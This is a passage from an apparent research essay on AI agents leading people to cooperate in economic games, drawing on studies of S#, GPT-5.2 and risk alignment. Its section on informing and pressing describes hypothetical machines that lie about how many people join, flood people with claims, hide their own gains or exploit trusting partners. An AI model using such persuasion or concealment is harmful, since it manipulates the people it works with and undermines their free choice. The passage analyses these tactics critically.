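Where the partner could gain by cheating, the machine also needs to commit to a response. Crandall and colleagues use a prisoner's dilemma in which two cooperators get 3 points each, two defectors get 1 each, and a lone defector gets 5. When a partner breaks an agreement to cooperate, S# punishes until the partner's total since the breach is lower than cooperation would have brought. After one round of punishment, the partner has 5 + 1 = 6 points, the same as from two rounds of cooperation. S# therefore punishes for a second round, which leaves the partner with 7 points instead of 9. It then sends a message of forgiveness and offers the agreement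 again. S# announces the threat at the start, so the partner can work out that cheating would leave them worse off.

The machine sacrifices the most when it joins the plan before it has any evidence that its partner will, and so risks taking the first loss itself. Dong, Montero and Possajennikov (2017) compared leading by example with leading by talk in groups of people. In their *minimum effort game*, everyone's return depends on the lowest effort in the group, so any effort above that level is wasted. Some leaders suggested an effort level, and others moved first to set an example. Both methods had some success in new groups, but neither could rescue groups with a history of low effort, because some members did not follow the leader. A machine should therefore try to lead early. It will probably also find one partner easier to lead than a group, where a single doubter can spoil the plan.

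### What talk did for S#

The main early evidence that a machine can lead people comes from experiments that Crandall and colleagues published in 2018. They first compared 25 algorithms for repeated games on six measures, in games of 100, 1,000 and 50,000 rounds. Only S++, which is S# without the talk, was among the best on every measure at every length. It did far less well with people, as S++ and its human partners cooperated in fewer than 30% of rounds in four games of at least 50 rounds, though pairs of people did not cooperate consistently either.

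Here, two players cooperate when they reach the outcome that maximises the product of their gains over what each could guarantee alone. This measure favours balanced results, so a round in which S++ successfully bullied its partner did not count as cooperation.

The researchers then added the talk and ran three studies, in which 220 people played 472 repeated games. In the last study, 66 people played the prisoner's dilemma, Chicken and the Alternator Game, in which the best plan is to alternate between two unequal outcomes. They played with each other or with S# through a computer that hid the partner's identity. In some games, both players could choose messages from 19 set phrases to send before each round.

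Without messages, pairs of people did not cooperate often, and neither did people paired with S#. Messages doubled the rate of cooperation for both kinds of pair. Two copies of S# cooperated more than either kind, and even without messages they cooperated as much as pairs of people who could exchange them.

Crandall and colleagues credit three features of S#. It talks with its partner, which helped pairs start cooperating sooner. It has a range of strategies, which lets it cope with different games and partners. Its way of choosing among them means that it rarely departs from the plan once both sides are cooperating. The evidence for the talk comes from games with people, but the evidence for the other two features comes mostly from matches between algorithms, so it is less certain how much they matter when the partner is human.

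Loyalty and honesty explain most of the gap between pairs of people and pairs of S#. Many people abandoned a cooperative pattern that was working, and they almost always earned less as a result. A sizeable share also broke their word, whereas S# usually did what it had proposed. The researchers estimate that if people had been as loyal and honest as S#, human pairs would have cooperated nearly as much as two copies of the algorithm. (The estimate assumes that nothing else about their play would have changed.)

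S# sent more threats and hostile messages than people did, and less praise. Participants still rated its messages about as useful as a person's, but many could not tell that it was a machine. They might have taken the threats less well if they had known.

### Language models that talk before they play

In the experiment by Anwar and Georgalos, everyone who played GPT-5.2 knew that it was an AI. People cooperated in 49% of rounds when they could not chat with it and in 84% when they could chat once before each series of rounds. When they could chat before every round, the rate was about the same, at 85%.

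The model's tendency to open with cooperation was not enough by itself, since it did so with or without a chat. In the silent games, between 50% and 65% of people opened with cooperation, depending on the series. Experience helped, as the share of rounds in which both sides cooperated rose from 34% in the first three series to 52% in the last three. A short conversation helped much more, starting in the first round. People were not randomly assigned to the chat, since the silent games took place in Birmingham and the games with chat in Lancaster, but a gap of 35 percentage points is too large to explain by the choice of university.

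The chats do not show whether the model influenced people by proposing a plan or by threatening to punish defection. When it described a strategy, it nearly always chose one that answers defection with defection, so people heard the plan and the threat together. The model also punished more harshly than S#. In the silent games, it usually went on punishing a defector until the series ended, so a partner who regretted cheating could not restore cooperation.

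Communication also seems to help when the machine cannot punish. Niszczota, Grzegorczyk and Pastukhov report in *People Are Highly Cooperative with Large Language Models* that people cooperate with language models especially when they can communicate. According to Anwar and Georgalos, communication had this effect in games played only once, where nobody can return a favour or retaliate.

Talk should help even more in the stag hunt, where the only obstacle to cooperation is doubt about the partner. PsyPost's *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* (2026) describes an experiment in which people who knew they were playing an AI tended to choose the safe option. They expected the AI not to cooperate, although it usually did. A believable message could have corrected that expectation.

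But people may not believe the message. In *Chatbot or Humanaut?* (2024), advice from a person led to more cooperation in a stag hunt than advice from generative AI. That AI only gave advice, so it could not support that advice by joining the hunt itself. It was also older than GPT-5.2.

A clear and friendly message can also fail to bring about cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where trust alone is not enough. In *Overcoming the Machine Penalty with Imperfectly Fair AI Agents*, students cooperated less with the always-cooperative agents than with the fair agents, even though they rated the always-cooperative agents' messages as clearer, more concrete and more courteous.

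None of these language models had to persuade anyone to take a small share first and wait for a larger one. The best evidence on that kind of plan still comes from the Alternator Game and from the robot Tibor's strategy signals in the Block Dilemma.

### When the machine should join

In the stag hunt, how far talk must raise the probability p that the person joins depends on whose points the machine counts. Joining is the machine's better choice when p is above 70% if it counts only its own points, but above 35% if it counts the pair's total. The second threshold follows because the expected total is 7 + 13p when the machine joins and 14 − 7p when it plays safe.

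| Chance that the person joins | Expected total if the machine joins | Expected total if it plays safe |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 9.6 | 12.6 |
| 35% | 11.55 | 11.55 |
| 60% | 14.8 | 9.8 |
| 90% | 18.7 | 7.7 |

Suppose the person has a 20% chance of joining without a conversation. The machine then does best by playing safe, and the expected total is 12.6. If a conversation raises the chance to 60%, the machine should join, and the expected total rises to 14.8.

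A conversation that only partly persuades the person can lower the expected total. If it raises the probability that the person joins from 20% to 40%, the machine's best choice is to join, but the expected total is then 12.2, compared with 12.6 without talking. The total falls because the players are now more likely to choose differently, which wastes points whichever of them joins alone. Starting from 20%, talking is worthwhile only if it raises the probability above about 43%, at least in a single round.

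The extra points go to the person, whose expected score rises from 5.6 to 8.8, while the machine's falls from 7 to 6. A machine that maximized only its own score would therefore still play safe at 60%. If it persuaded the person to join and then played safe, the person's expected score would fall to 2.8, half of what they could expect without any conversation. A designer therefore has to make sure that the machine will join before letting it recommend joining.

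### When the person carries the loss

If the machine joins, the person cannot lose by following it. They get 10 points if they follow. If they don't, they get 7, the same as each of two cautious players would get, and the machine gets nothing.

Suppose instead that the person has to commit first, and the machine then does its part only 60% of the time, perhaps because another user sometimes needs it. When it fails, it falls back on the safe option and gets 7 points. The expected total is again 14.8 points, but the machine's share is now 8.8 and the person's is 6, which is less than the sure 7 they gave up. A machine that maximised the total would recommend this plan whenever its reliability was above 54%. A risk-neutral person should refuse below 70%, and a person with square-root utility below 84%.

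If the machine can transfer points, it can close this gap by giving the person its 7 points whenever it fails to join. The person then gets either 10 or 7 again, so their expected score returns to 8.8. The total stays the same, and the machine's expected score is 6.

A machine can't compensate people for some losses. For example, a driverless car that signals a pedestrian to cross is proposing an efficient plan, but the pedestrian gets hurt if the car then fails to stop. The car can safely propose this plan only after it has stopped where the pedestrian can see it.

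### Informing and pressing

The expected total depends on how much the machine's message raises the chance that its partner joins, but not on how the message does this. If the machine falsely said that nine in ten people join, and the lie worked as well as an honest message, the expected total would still be 14.8. This strengthens the objection that leading people can become manipulation, especially as machines become more persuasive.

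AI systems are already very persuasive in writing. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments by the University of Oxford and the UK AI Security Institute, with 18,978 conversations in all. AI systems shifted people's views on British policy questions by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the questions and prepared for them. In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, compared with about 7 pence for talking to a professional fundraiser.

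The AI's advantage seems to come from making more claims. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation. When it was limited to human speed and message length, it made about 12 and did no better than debaters who had trained against it. Across 13 experimental conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate ones. People also failed to notice falsehoods. Their sense that their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of claims that were false (a correlation of 0.05).

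Changing someone's opinion of a policy is different from proposing a joint plan. A person who joins a stag hunt on false information sees the result at the end of the round and can be warier in the next. The effect on opinions also faded, from 12.9 points to 1.9 among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later. But someone who makes a single large commitment on the day of the conversation, such as a joint investment, benefits from neither the chance to be warier next time nor the fading of the effect.

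People may also stop guarding against exploitation by a machine that has treated them well. Anwar and Georgalos estimate that 40% of those who chatted with GPT-5.2 before every round cooperated unconditionally, compared with 15% of those who had a human partner. The estimate is imprecise because in most rounds nobody had yet defected, and until someone does, unconditional and conditional cooperation look the same. If it is roughly right, a machine that defected could have exploited many of these people.

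A machine informs its partner rather than pressuring them if its claims are true, the partner can refuse the plan, and the machine has no hidden gain from it. Its claims about itself must be true too, so a machine that does its part 60% of the time should say so. People are poor at spotting false claims, so the designer has to check them. The designer should also limit how many claims the machine makes. The stag hunt needs two or three, and a partner can't weigh 37 even if they are all true.

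A partner who is free to refuse a plan can decline it and still get the safe result, without being punished or asked endlessly. The punishing strategies in S# respond to any profitable departure from the plan, even if the partner never accepted it. A machine that leads should instead punish a partner only for breaking a plan they agreed to, and otherwise go back to the safe option.

Hidden gains are the hardest to rule out, because a machine can conceal one without saying anything false. In the earlier game with unequal shares, it could tell the person that the 14–4 split yields 18 points in total instead of 14, that the machine will take 14 of the 18, and that the person is free to refuse. All of this is true, but taking turns also yields 18 points a round, and the machine averages 14 points instead of 9 by leaving that out. To lead honestly, it would have to mention taking turns and say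 what it gains from each plan and who receives its points.

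## Whether human caution and fairness should be respected or corrected

A person may refuse a machine's plan even after the machine explains it honestly and offers to go first. They may prefer the safe 7 points in the stag hunt, or reject a split that gives them the smaller share. The designer has to decide beforehand whether the machine should treat such a refusal as the person's preference or as a mistake to correct.

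### The argument for respect

One side argues as follows:

1. The person bears the outcome.
2. Their caution and sense of fairness express what they want.
3. A machine that works with people should serve what they want.

So the machine should go along with the person's caution and sense of fairness, even if this costs some efficiency.

In a cooperative task, though, each player's choices also affect others. A player who refuses the stag hunt after the other has joined keeps 7 points and leaves the other with nothing. Someone who favors respecting human caution and fairness can reply with the narrower claim that people have authority only over what they themselves put at risk. They may keep their own 7 points, but they can't decide what others do with theirs. This claim still covers many cases, such as the silent Block Dilemma, where the person bore nearly all of the loss.

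It is also doubtful that people's choices express a settled wish. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (Clatterbuck, Castro and Muñoz Morán, 2024) examines what attitude to risk an AI agent should have when it acts for a user. One difficulty is that the same person may buy both lottery tickets and insurance, which a single attitude to risk does not easily explain. But some of the inconsistency comes from how researchers measure risk attitudes. The paper cites a survey of 22,000 Germans in which asking people directly how willing they were to take risks gave a fairly reliable estimate of their attitude. One underlying trait accounted for about 60% of the variation in their answers. People do seem to have a general attitude to risk, even if their choices between lotteries are a poor guide to it.

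Even a steady attitude might only be a means to something else. Suppose a financial adviser gambles a cautious client's retirement savings without asking, and wins. The client has lost nothing if they are cautious only to have money later, but they have lost something if they also mind being exposed to the risk. A machine can't tell which is true by watching the client choose safe investments, which is a good reason to ask.

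People don't generally expect human helpers to do whatever their clients want. A doctor doesn't have to order every test an anxious patient asks for, but can't operate on a patient who refuses surgery. Likewise, a machine can decline to help with a plan it rates as wasteful, but that does not entitle it to gamble with the person's stake.

### The argument for efficiency

The other side starts from the mistakes people make:

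1. Some caution, and some resistance to unequal shares, comes from errors or missing information.
2. People would endorse the more efficient outcome on reflection.

So the machine should aim at that outcome.

Caution can be called an error without assuming that everyone ought to be risk-neutral, because people can also go wrong by their own standards. Clatterbuck and colleagues describe a bet that pays $1,000 on heads and loses $750 on tails. Many people would refuse one such bet but accept a hundred. The average gain is $125 a bet (their report gives $250, which is the combined gain from one win and one loss). A hundred bets bring in $12,500 on average, with about a 7% chance of losing money overall.

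Suppose someone weighs losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains, as in prospect theory, but otherwise values every dollar equally. If they judge a series of bets by its final total, they refuse a series of five but accept a series of six. If they are offered the bet once a week and judge each one separately, they refuse every time and miss a series they would have accepted as a whole. This is a mistake by their own standards, unless an early loss would ruin them before the series ends.

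The claim about reflection is easier to abuse. Nobody observes what people would think on reflection, so a designer can say they would approve of whatever the machine maximises. The best safeguard is to let people reflect and see what they do. In the Block Dilemma, people often took turns once they could talk, while none of the silent pairs did. They endorsed the efficient plan when they could agree on it beforehand, but they might not have approved of a silent machine that gambled on their cooperation.

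Someone who likes the outcome may still object to how the machine achieved it. Philosophers use *paternalism* to mean interfering with someone's choices, without their consent, for their own good. A machine that only proposes the efficient plan isn't paternalistic, since the person can say no. But in the predator task, a machine that picks location 9 to cancel out its partner's choice of 3 is doing much more than proposing a plan.

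The arguments for respect and for efficiency are largely compatible. People who accept either one can let the machine correct a false belief and leave a considered refusal alone. They disagree when it is unclear whether a particular refusal is considered or based on a false belief.

### Telling a preference from an error

A refusal is more likely to be a real preference if the person sticks to it after getting accurate information, talking it over, seeing the same choice described differently, and experiencing the results. These tests are fallible. For example, a discussion with a persuasive machine may wear people down instead of informing them. Even when people change their minds, their first choice was not necessarily an error.

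Caution can be reasonable when players can't communicate, even though much of it disappears once they can talk, both in the Block Dilemma and in games with language models. A risk-neutral player who thinks a silent partner has a 50% chance of joining the stag hunt is right to play safe, and is also right to join if a conversation raises that estimate to 90%. Only the player's information has changed. The machine should therefore provide that information if it can, and otherwise has no grounds for treating the caution as a mistake.

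A cleaner test would hold the odds fixed. The machine could truthfully tell the person that it joins in 80% of rounds, check that they understood, and ask again. Someone who still refuses, and who also turns down a lottery with the same odds and payoffs, has the kind of preference that the argument for respect is meant to cover.

Loss aversion is most sensitive to how a choice is described. *Reinforcement Learning Beyond Expectation* (2021) notes that people tend to play safe with gains and take risks with losses. Suppose a person can take $500 or toss a coin for $1,000. Now suppose they first get $1,000, then must either hand back $500 or toss a coin to hand back all or nothing. The final amounts are the same, but the median estimates from prospect theory predict that a typical person takes the sure amount in the first case and tosses the coin in the second.

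If someone switches like this, their choice depends on the description, and the test can't show which of the two answers they should have given. A machine that chose the description to get a particular answer would be exploiting the inconsistency. It would be better to show the person both descriptions and let them choose again. Some people will still give the loss more weight, perhaps because they know from experience how much losing bothers them, and the machine should treat that as a preference.

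The dislike of unequal shares holds up better than caution does. It responds to information, since people mind getting ahead of a machine only if a person receives its earnings, but a sensible preference about fairness ought to depend on who gets the money. Discussion doesn't remove the dislike. In the Block Dilemma, talking made people less cautious but also helped them insist on equal turns.

A change of viewpoint has more effect. *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) proposes that people compare algorithms as if they didn't know which position they would occupy. When Gates and colleagues later put participants in roughly this situation, as one of the two hotel guests, support for the drink best for the less happy guest dropped to about half. So people's concern for the worse-off depends partly on their viewpoint, but much of it remains when they don't know which position they will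 occupy.

### What people choose after playing

People can also try several machines and pick the one they like. Mayer, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Collaboration*, had 287 people in the United States play a game in which a person and an AI agent catch moving targets for points. Some targets are worth more than others, and each disappears once either player catches it. The goal is to maximise the team's total, which the screen shows alongside both players' scores. Each participant played three-minute rounds with two of five agents, first with one limit on the number of targets (5 or 15) and then with the other.

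All five agents used the same planning algorithm, with different restrictions. Each percentage is the share of comparisons in which participants preferred that agent to another.

| Agent | Behaviour | Preferred, up to 5 targets | Preferred, up to 15 targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorant | Plans its best route whatever the person is doing | 20% | 23% |
| Omit | Leaves alone the targets that the person is about to catch | 65% | 62% |
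| Divide | Like Omit, but stays in the other half of the area | 49% | 68% |
| Delay | Like Omit, but pauses between targets about as long as the person does | 50% | 54% |
| Bottom-Feeder | Like Omit, but goes for the least valuable targets | 67% | 44% |

The Ignorant agent scored the most points itself, and its human partners scored the fewest. With few targets, its teams scored highest, with Omit's teams close behind. With many targets, Omit's teams were slightly ahead, but the difference was too small to count as evidence. Participants clearly preferred Omit in both settings, so in this game a designer could give them the agent they wanted with almost no loss in team score.

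Mayer and colleagues then found that the gap between a participant's score and the agent's predicted the participant's choices, while neither score alone made a noticeable difference. Participants minded being behind more than being ahead. When there were few targets, they also avoided agents that often took a target they were already chasing. The researchers interpret the effect of the gap as inequity aversion and conclude that people want to contribute meaningfully to the team.

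The results for Delay suggest that equal scores are not enough to satisfy people. Delay was as considerate as Omit but also paused, which was meant to bring its score closer to the person's. Among participants who had played with both, 77% preferred Omit when there were few targets and 65% when there were many. These figures are rough, because only about 29 people compared each pair of agents. Bottom-Feeder also lost its popularity when there were plenty of valuable targets and it ignored them. People seem to want a machine that stays out of their way, but not one that wastes its abilities to make them look better.

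Participants held this preference even though they could see the scores and had a little experience playing with both agents. The stakes differed from those in most of the games described so far, because Mayer and colleagues paid everyone a flat $5. A person who fell behind lost no money, and the agent gained none. The study is good evidence that people dislike a partner who pushes them aside, but weaker evidence of how much money they would give up for equal shares.

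### Deciding in advance

People might also choose differently if they had to settle on a policy before the game, when no one has yet annoyed or disappointed them. Fernández Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma*, using a version of the collective-risk dilemma. Six players start with 40 units each and can put 0, 2 or 4 into a common pool in each of ten rounds. If the pool reaches 120, everyone keeps what they have left. If it doesn't, there is a 90% chance that they all lose everything.

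A fair share is therefore 20 units each. A player who contributes less can keep the difference if the others make up the shortfall, so the group can fail if players doubt the others or resent free riders.

Eight of 12 groups reached the target when people played for themselves. Thirteen of 15 groups reached it when participants had to choose one of five programs to play for them and couldn't change it later, as did seven of eight when participants set the program's rules themselves. The improvement is promising but uncertain, because even with both kinds of delegation combined, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in the same direction about one time in six.

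Fewer participants picked the program that never contributed than the researchers' model of human play had predicted, and more picked the one that always gave the maximum. In *Delegation to autonomous agents promotes cooperation in collective-risk dilemmas* (Domingos, Terrucha and colleagues, 2021), an earlier version of the study, most participants said they wanted to maximize the group's chance of success. The researchers think deciding in advance makes people consider what they want instead of reacting emotionally to others' moves. If so, some of the withholding in ordinary play does not reflect what people would want if they thought about it.

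Some of it may also rest on false beliefs. In a third version, three people played with three programs, and 11 of 16 groups succeeded. Of the 15 people in the groups that failed, 12 thought the humans had contributed more, but the programs had contributed very slightly more.

*Humans program artificial delegates to accurately solve collective-risk dilemmas but lack precision* (Terrucha, Fernández Domingos and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger experiment, in which 460 people played in groups of four. Groups that missed a target of 80 had a 50% chance of losing everything. People who programmed an agent contributed in more rounds than people who played for themselves. But when players could choose among five amounts in each round, only about half of the groups with agents reached the target, compared with 91% of the groups without them. With three amounts, the success rates did not differ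 significantly.

Terrucha and colleagues attribute these groups' failures to a lack of precision. The programs responded to what the other players contributed, but the groups' totals varied more widely around the target. In the first game with three amounts, groups with agents contributed about 92 units on average, well above the 80 they needed, but some still fell short. Payoffs within groups were also more unequal. After a failure, people who used agents raised their contributions in a second game, whereas groups that played for themselves tended to contribute less. Terrucha and colleagues suggest that people who program an agent decide in a "cold" state, with less emotion, though they also consider other explanations.

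These experiments do not show that people abandon caution when they think ahead. With a 50% risk, four players who each contribute 20 units reach the target and keep 20 for certain. If nobody contributes, each has an even chance of keeping 40 or nothing, which is also worth 20 on average. Reaching the target therefore benefits a cautious group but not a risk-neutral one. People who contributed more often when they planned ahead may have been just as cautious as the others but less inclined to retaliate.

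Most participants in the 2022 study also said they would rather play for themselves next time, although more would delegate again if they had set the rules. A machine that follows only what people decide in advance would therefore ignore their wish to stay in control. It could instead follow the plan by default and let the person change it during the game, which might also help groups hit the target.

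### Whose attitude to risk should count

So far, the cautious person has also been the machine's partner. But an AI agent may act for a user while cooperating with someone else, and then there are at least two people's attitudes to consider.

Clatterbuck and colleagues describe three positions, in which the agent must adopt the user's attitude, must follow some outside standard, or may use any reasonable attitude, including its developer's. They think adopting the user's attitude makes most sense for a *proxy*, such as an assistant that writes emails in the user's name. For a *tool*, which people use only for its results, developers can offer a few settings and publish how each has performed.

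Their model for tools is the menu of funds in a retirement plan. In one broker's illustration, $10,000 invested in 1970 would have grown to about $390,000 by 2014 in a conservative portfolio and $892,000 in an aggressive one. The largest loss along the way would have been 14% in the conservative portfolio and 44% in the aggressive one. An investor who sees both the returns and the losses can choose caution knowing how much growth it could give up.

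In a cooperative task, it helps to ask whose stake the machine is risking. Suppose it plays the stag hunt for a user who has square-root utility and will receive its points. It should join only if it is at least 84% confident that the partner will join, because it is risking the user's 7 points. The partner decides whether to risk their own 7 points. A bold partner may be more likely to join, and the machine should include that in its prediction, but the partner's boldness is no reason to take chances with the user's points.

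The typical person's attitude to risk is useful mainly when the machine knows nothing about the individual. In one set of experiments cited by Clatterbuck and colleagues, between 56% and 81% of participants were risk-averse, depending on the condition. A machine that assumed people were risk-averse would be right more often than not, but it would misjudge between 19% and 44% of them. It should drop the assumption once it has better evidence about the person.

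The philosopher Lara Buchak defends a stronger default. She argues that when we don't know someone's attitude to risk, we should choose as if they had the most cautious attitude that is still reasonable. In her example, a driver who finds that the back seatbelts don't work needs the passengers' permission to drive without fixing them, but not to fix them first and arrive late. Clatterbuck and colleagues object that this default accounts for the harm of exposing people to a loss but overlooks the harm of depriving them of a gain. For example, an investor who is willing to take risks has reason to complain if an adviser puts all their money into bonds.

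In joint action, a partner who joins can end up with nothing if the machine plays safe for its user. The seatbelt repair only delays the passengers, but here protecting the user can harm the partner. A machine that plans to play safe should at least tell the partner before they choose whether to join.

A machine that adopts its user's attitude to risk can also harm other people. Clatterbuck and colleagues imagine a passenger who is so anxious about being late that their driverless car goes 30 miles an hour over the speed limit to make sure of arriving on time. The passenger's caution about being late endangers everybody else on the road. Bold machines can also push cautious people to take more risks, just as fast traffic forces careful drivers to go faster than they would like.

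For these reasons, Clatterbuck and colleagues want developers to limit the risk attitudes that users can choose, publish track records, and make clear who is responsible for what. OpenAI, which develops such agents, funded their report. Developers also make a choice if they do nothing, because some current language models are close to risk-neutral without instructions, and that attitude then applies to every user who doesn't change it.

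### When a machine weighs losses as people do

A machine might use human caution to treat people more fairly, even if nobody has asked it to be cautious. Leqi, Prasad and Ravikumar (2019) explored this for programs that make predictions in *On Human-Aligned Risk Minimization*. Developers normally train such a program to minimize its average loss, where the loss measures how bad each error is. Leqi and colleagues replaced the average with measures inspired by prospect theory and report better results on fairness.

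For example, suppose one program causes a loss of 1 for eight people out of ten and a loss of 6 for the other two, while another causes a loss of 2.2 for everyone. The first has the lower average loss, 2.0, so ordinary training selects it. But with the probability weighting given earlier, a 20% chance counts as about 26%. The first program's weighted loss is then 1 + 0.26 × 5 = 2.3, so training selects the second program, which treats everyone equally.

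The same weighting can also work against fairness. A 50% chance counts as only 42%, so a program that served half of the population badly would have a weighted loss below its average loss. Suppose one program causes losses of 1 and 3 for two equal halves, and another causes a loss of 1.9 for everyone. Ordinary training picks the equal program because its average loss is lower. Under the weighted measure, the unequal program has a loss of 1 + 0.42 × 2 = 1.84, so it is chosen instead. In these examples, copying how people weigh probabilities protects a small group that does very badly, but not a large one.

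The result is harder to apply to cooperation. In prediction, fairness concerns how the program's errors fall on different people, who don't normally change their behaviour in response to how it weighs its losses, as a partner does. *Bounded Risk-Sensitive Markov Games* (2020) studies this kind of interaction by applying prospect theory to two people who must leave a room without colliding, where each person's best route depends on both people's attitudes to risk.

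In the stag hunt, the benefit can reverse. Suppose a machine correctly estimates an 80% chance that its partner will join. A machine with square-root utility needs 84% confidence to join, so it plays safe. It gets 7 points, and its partner gets 1.4 on average. A risk-neutral machine joins and gets 8 points on average, while its partner gets 9.4. The machine's human-like caution therefore reduces the average total from 17.4 points to 8.4 and makes the split much less equal.
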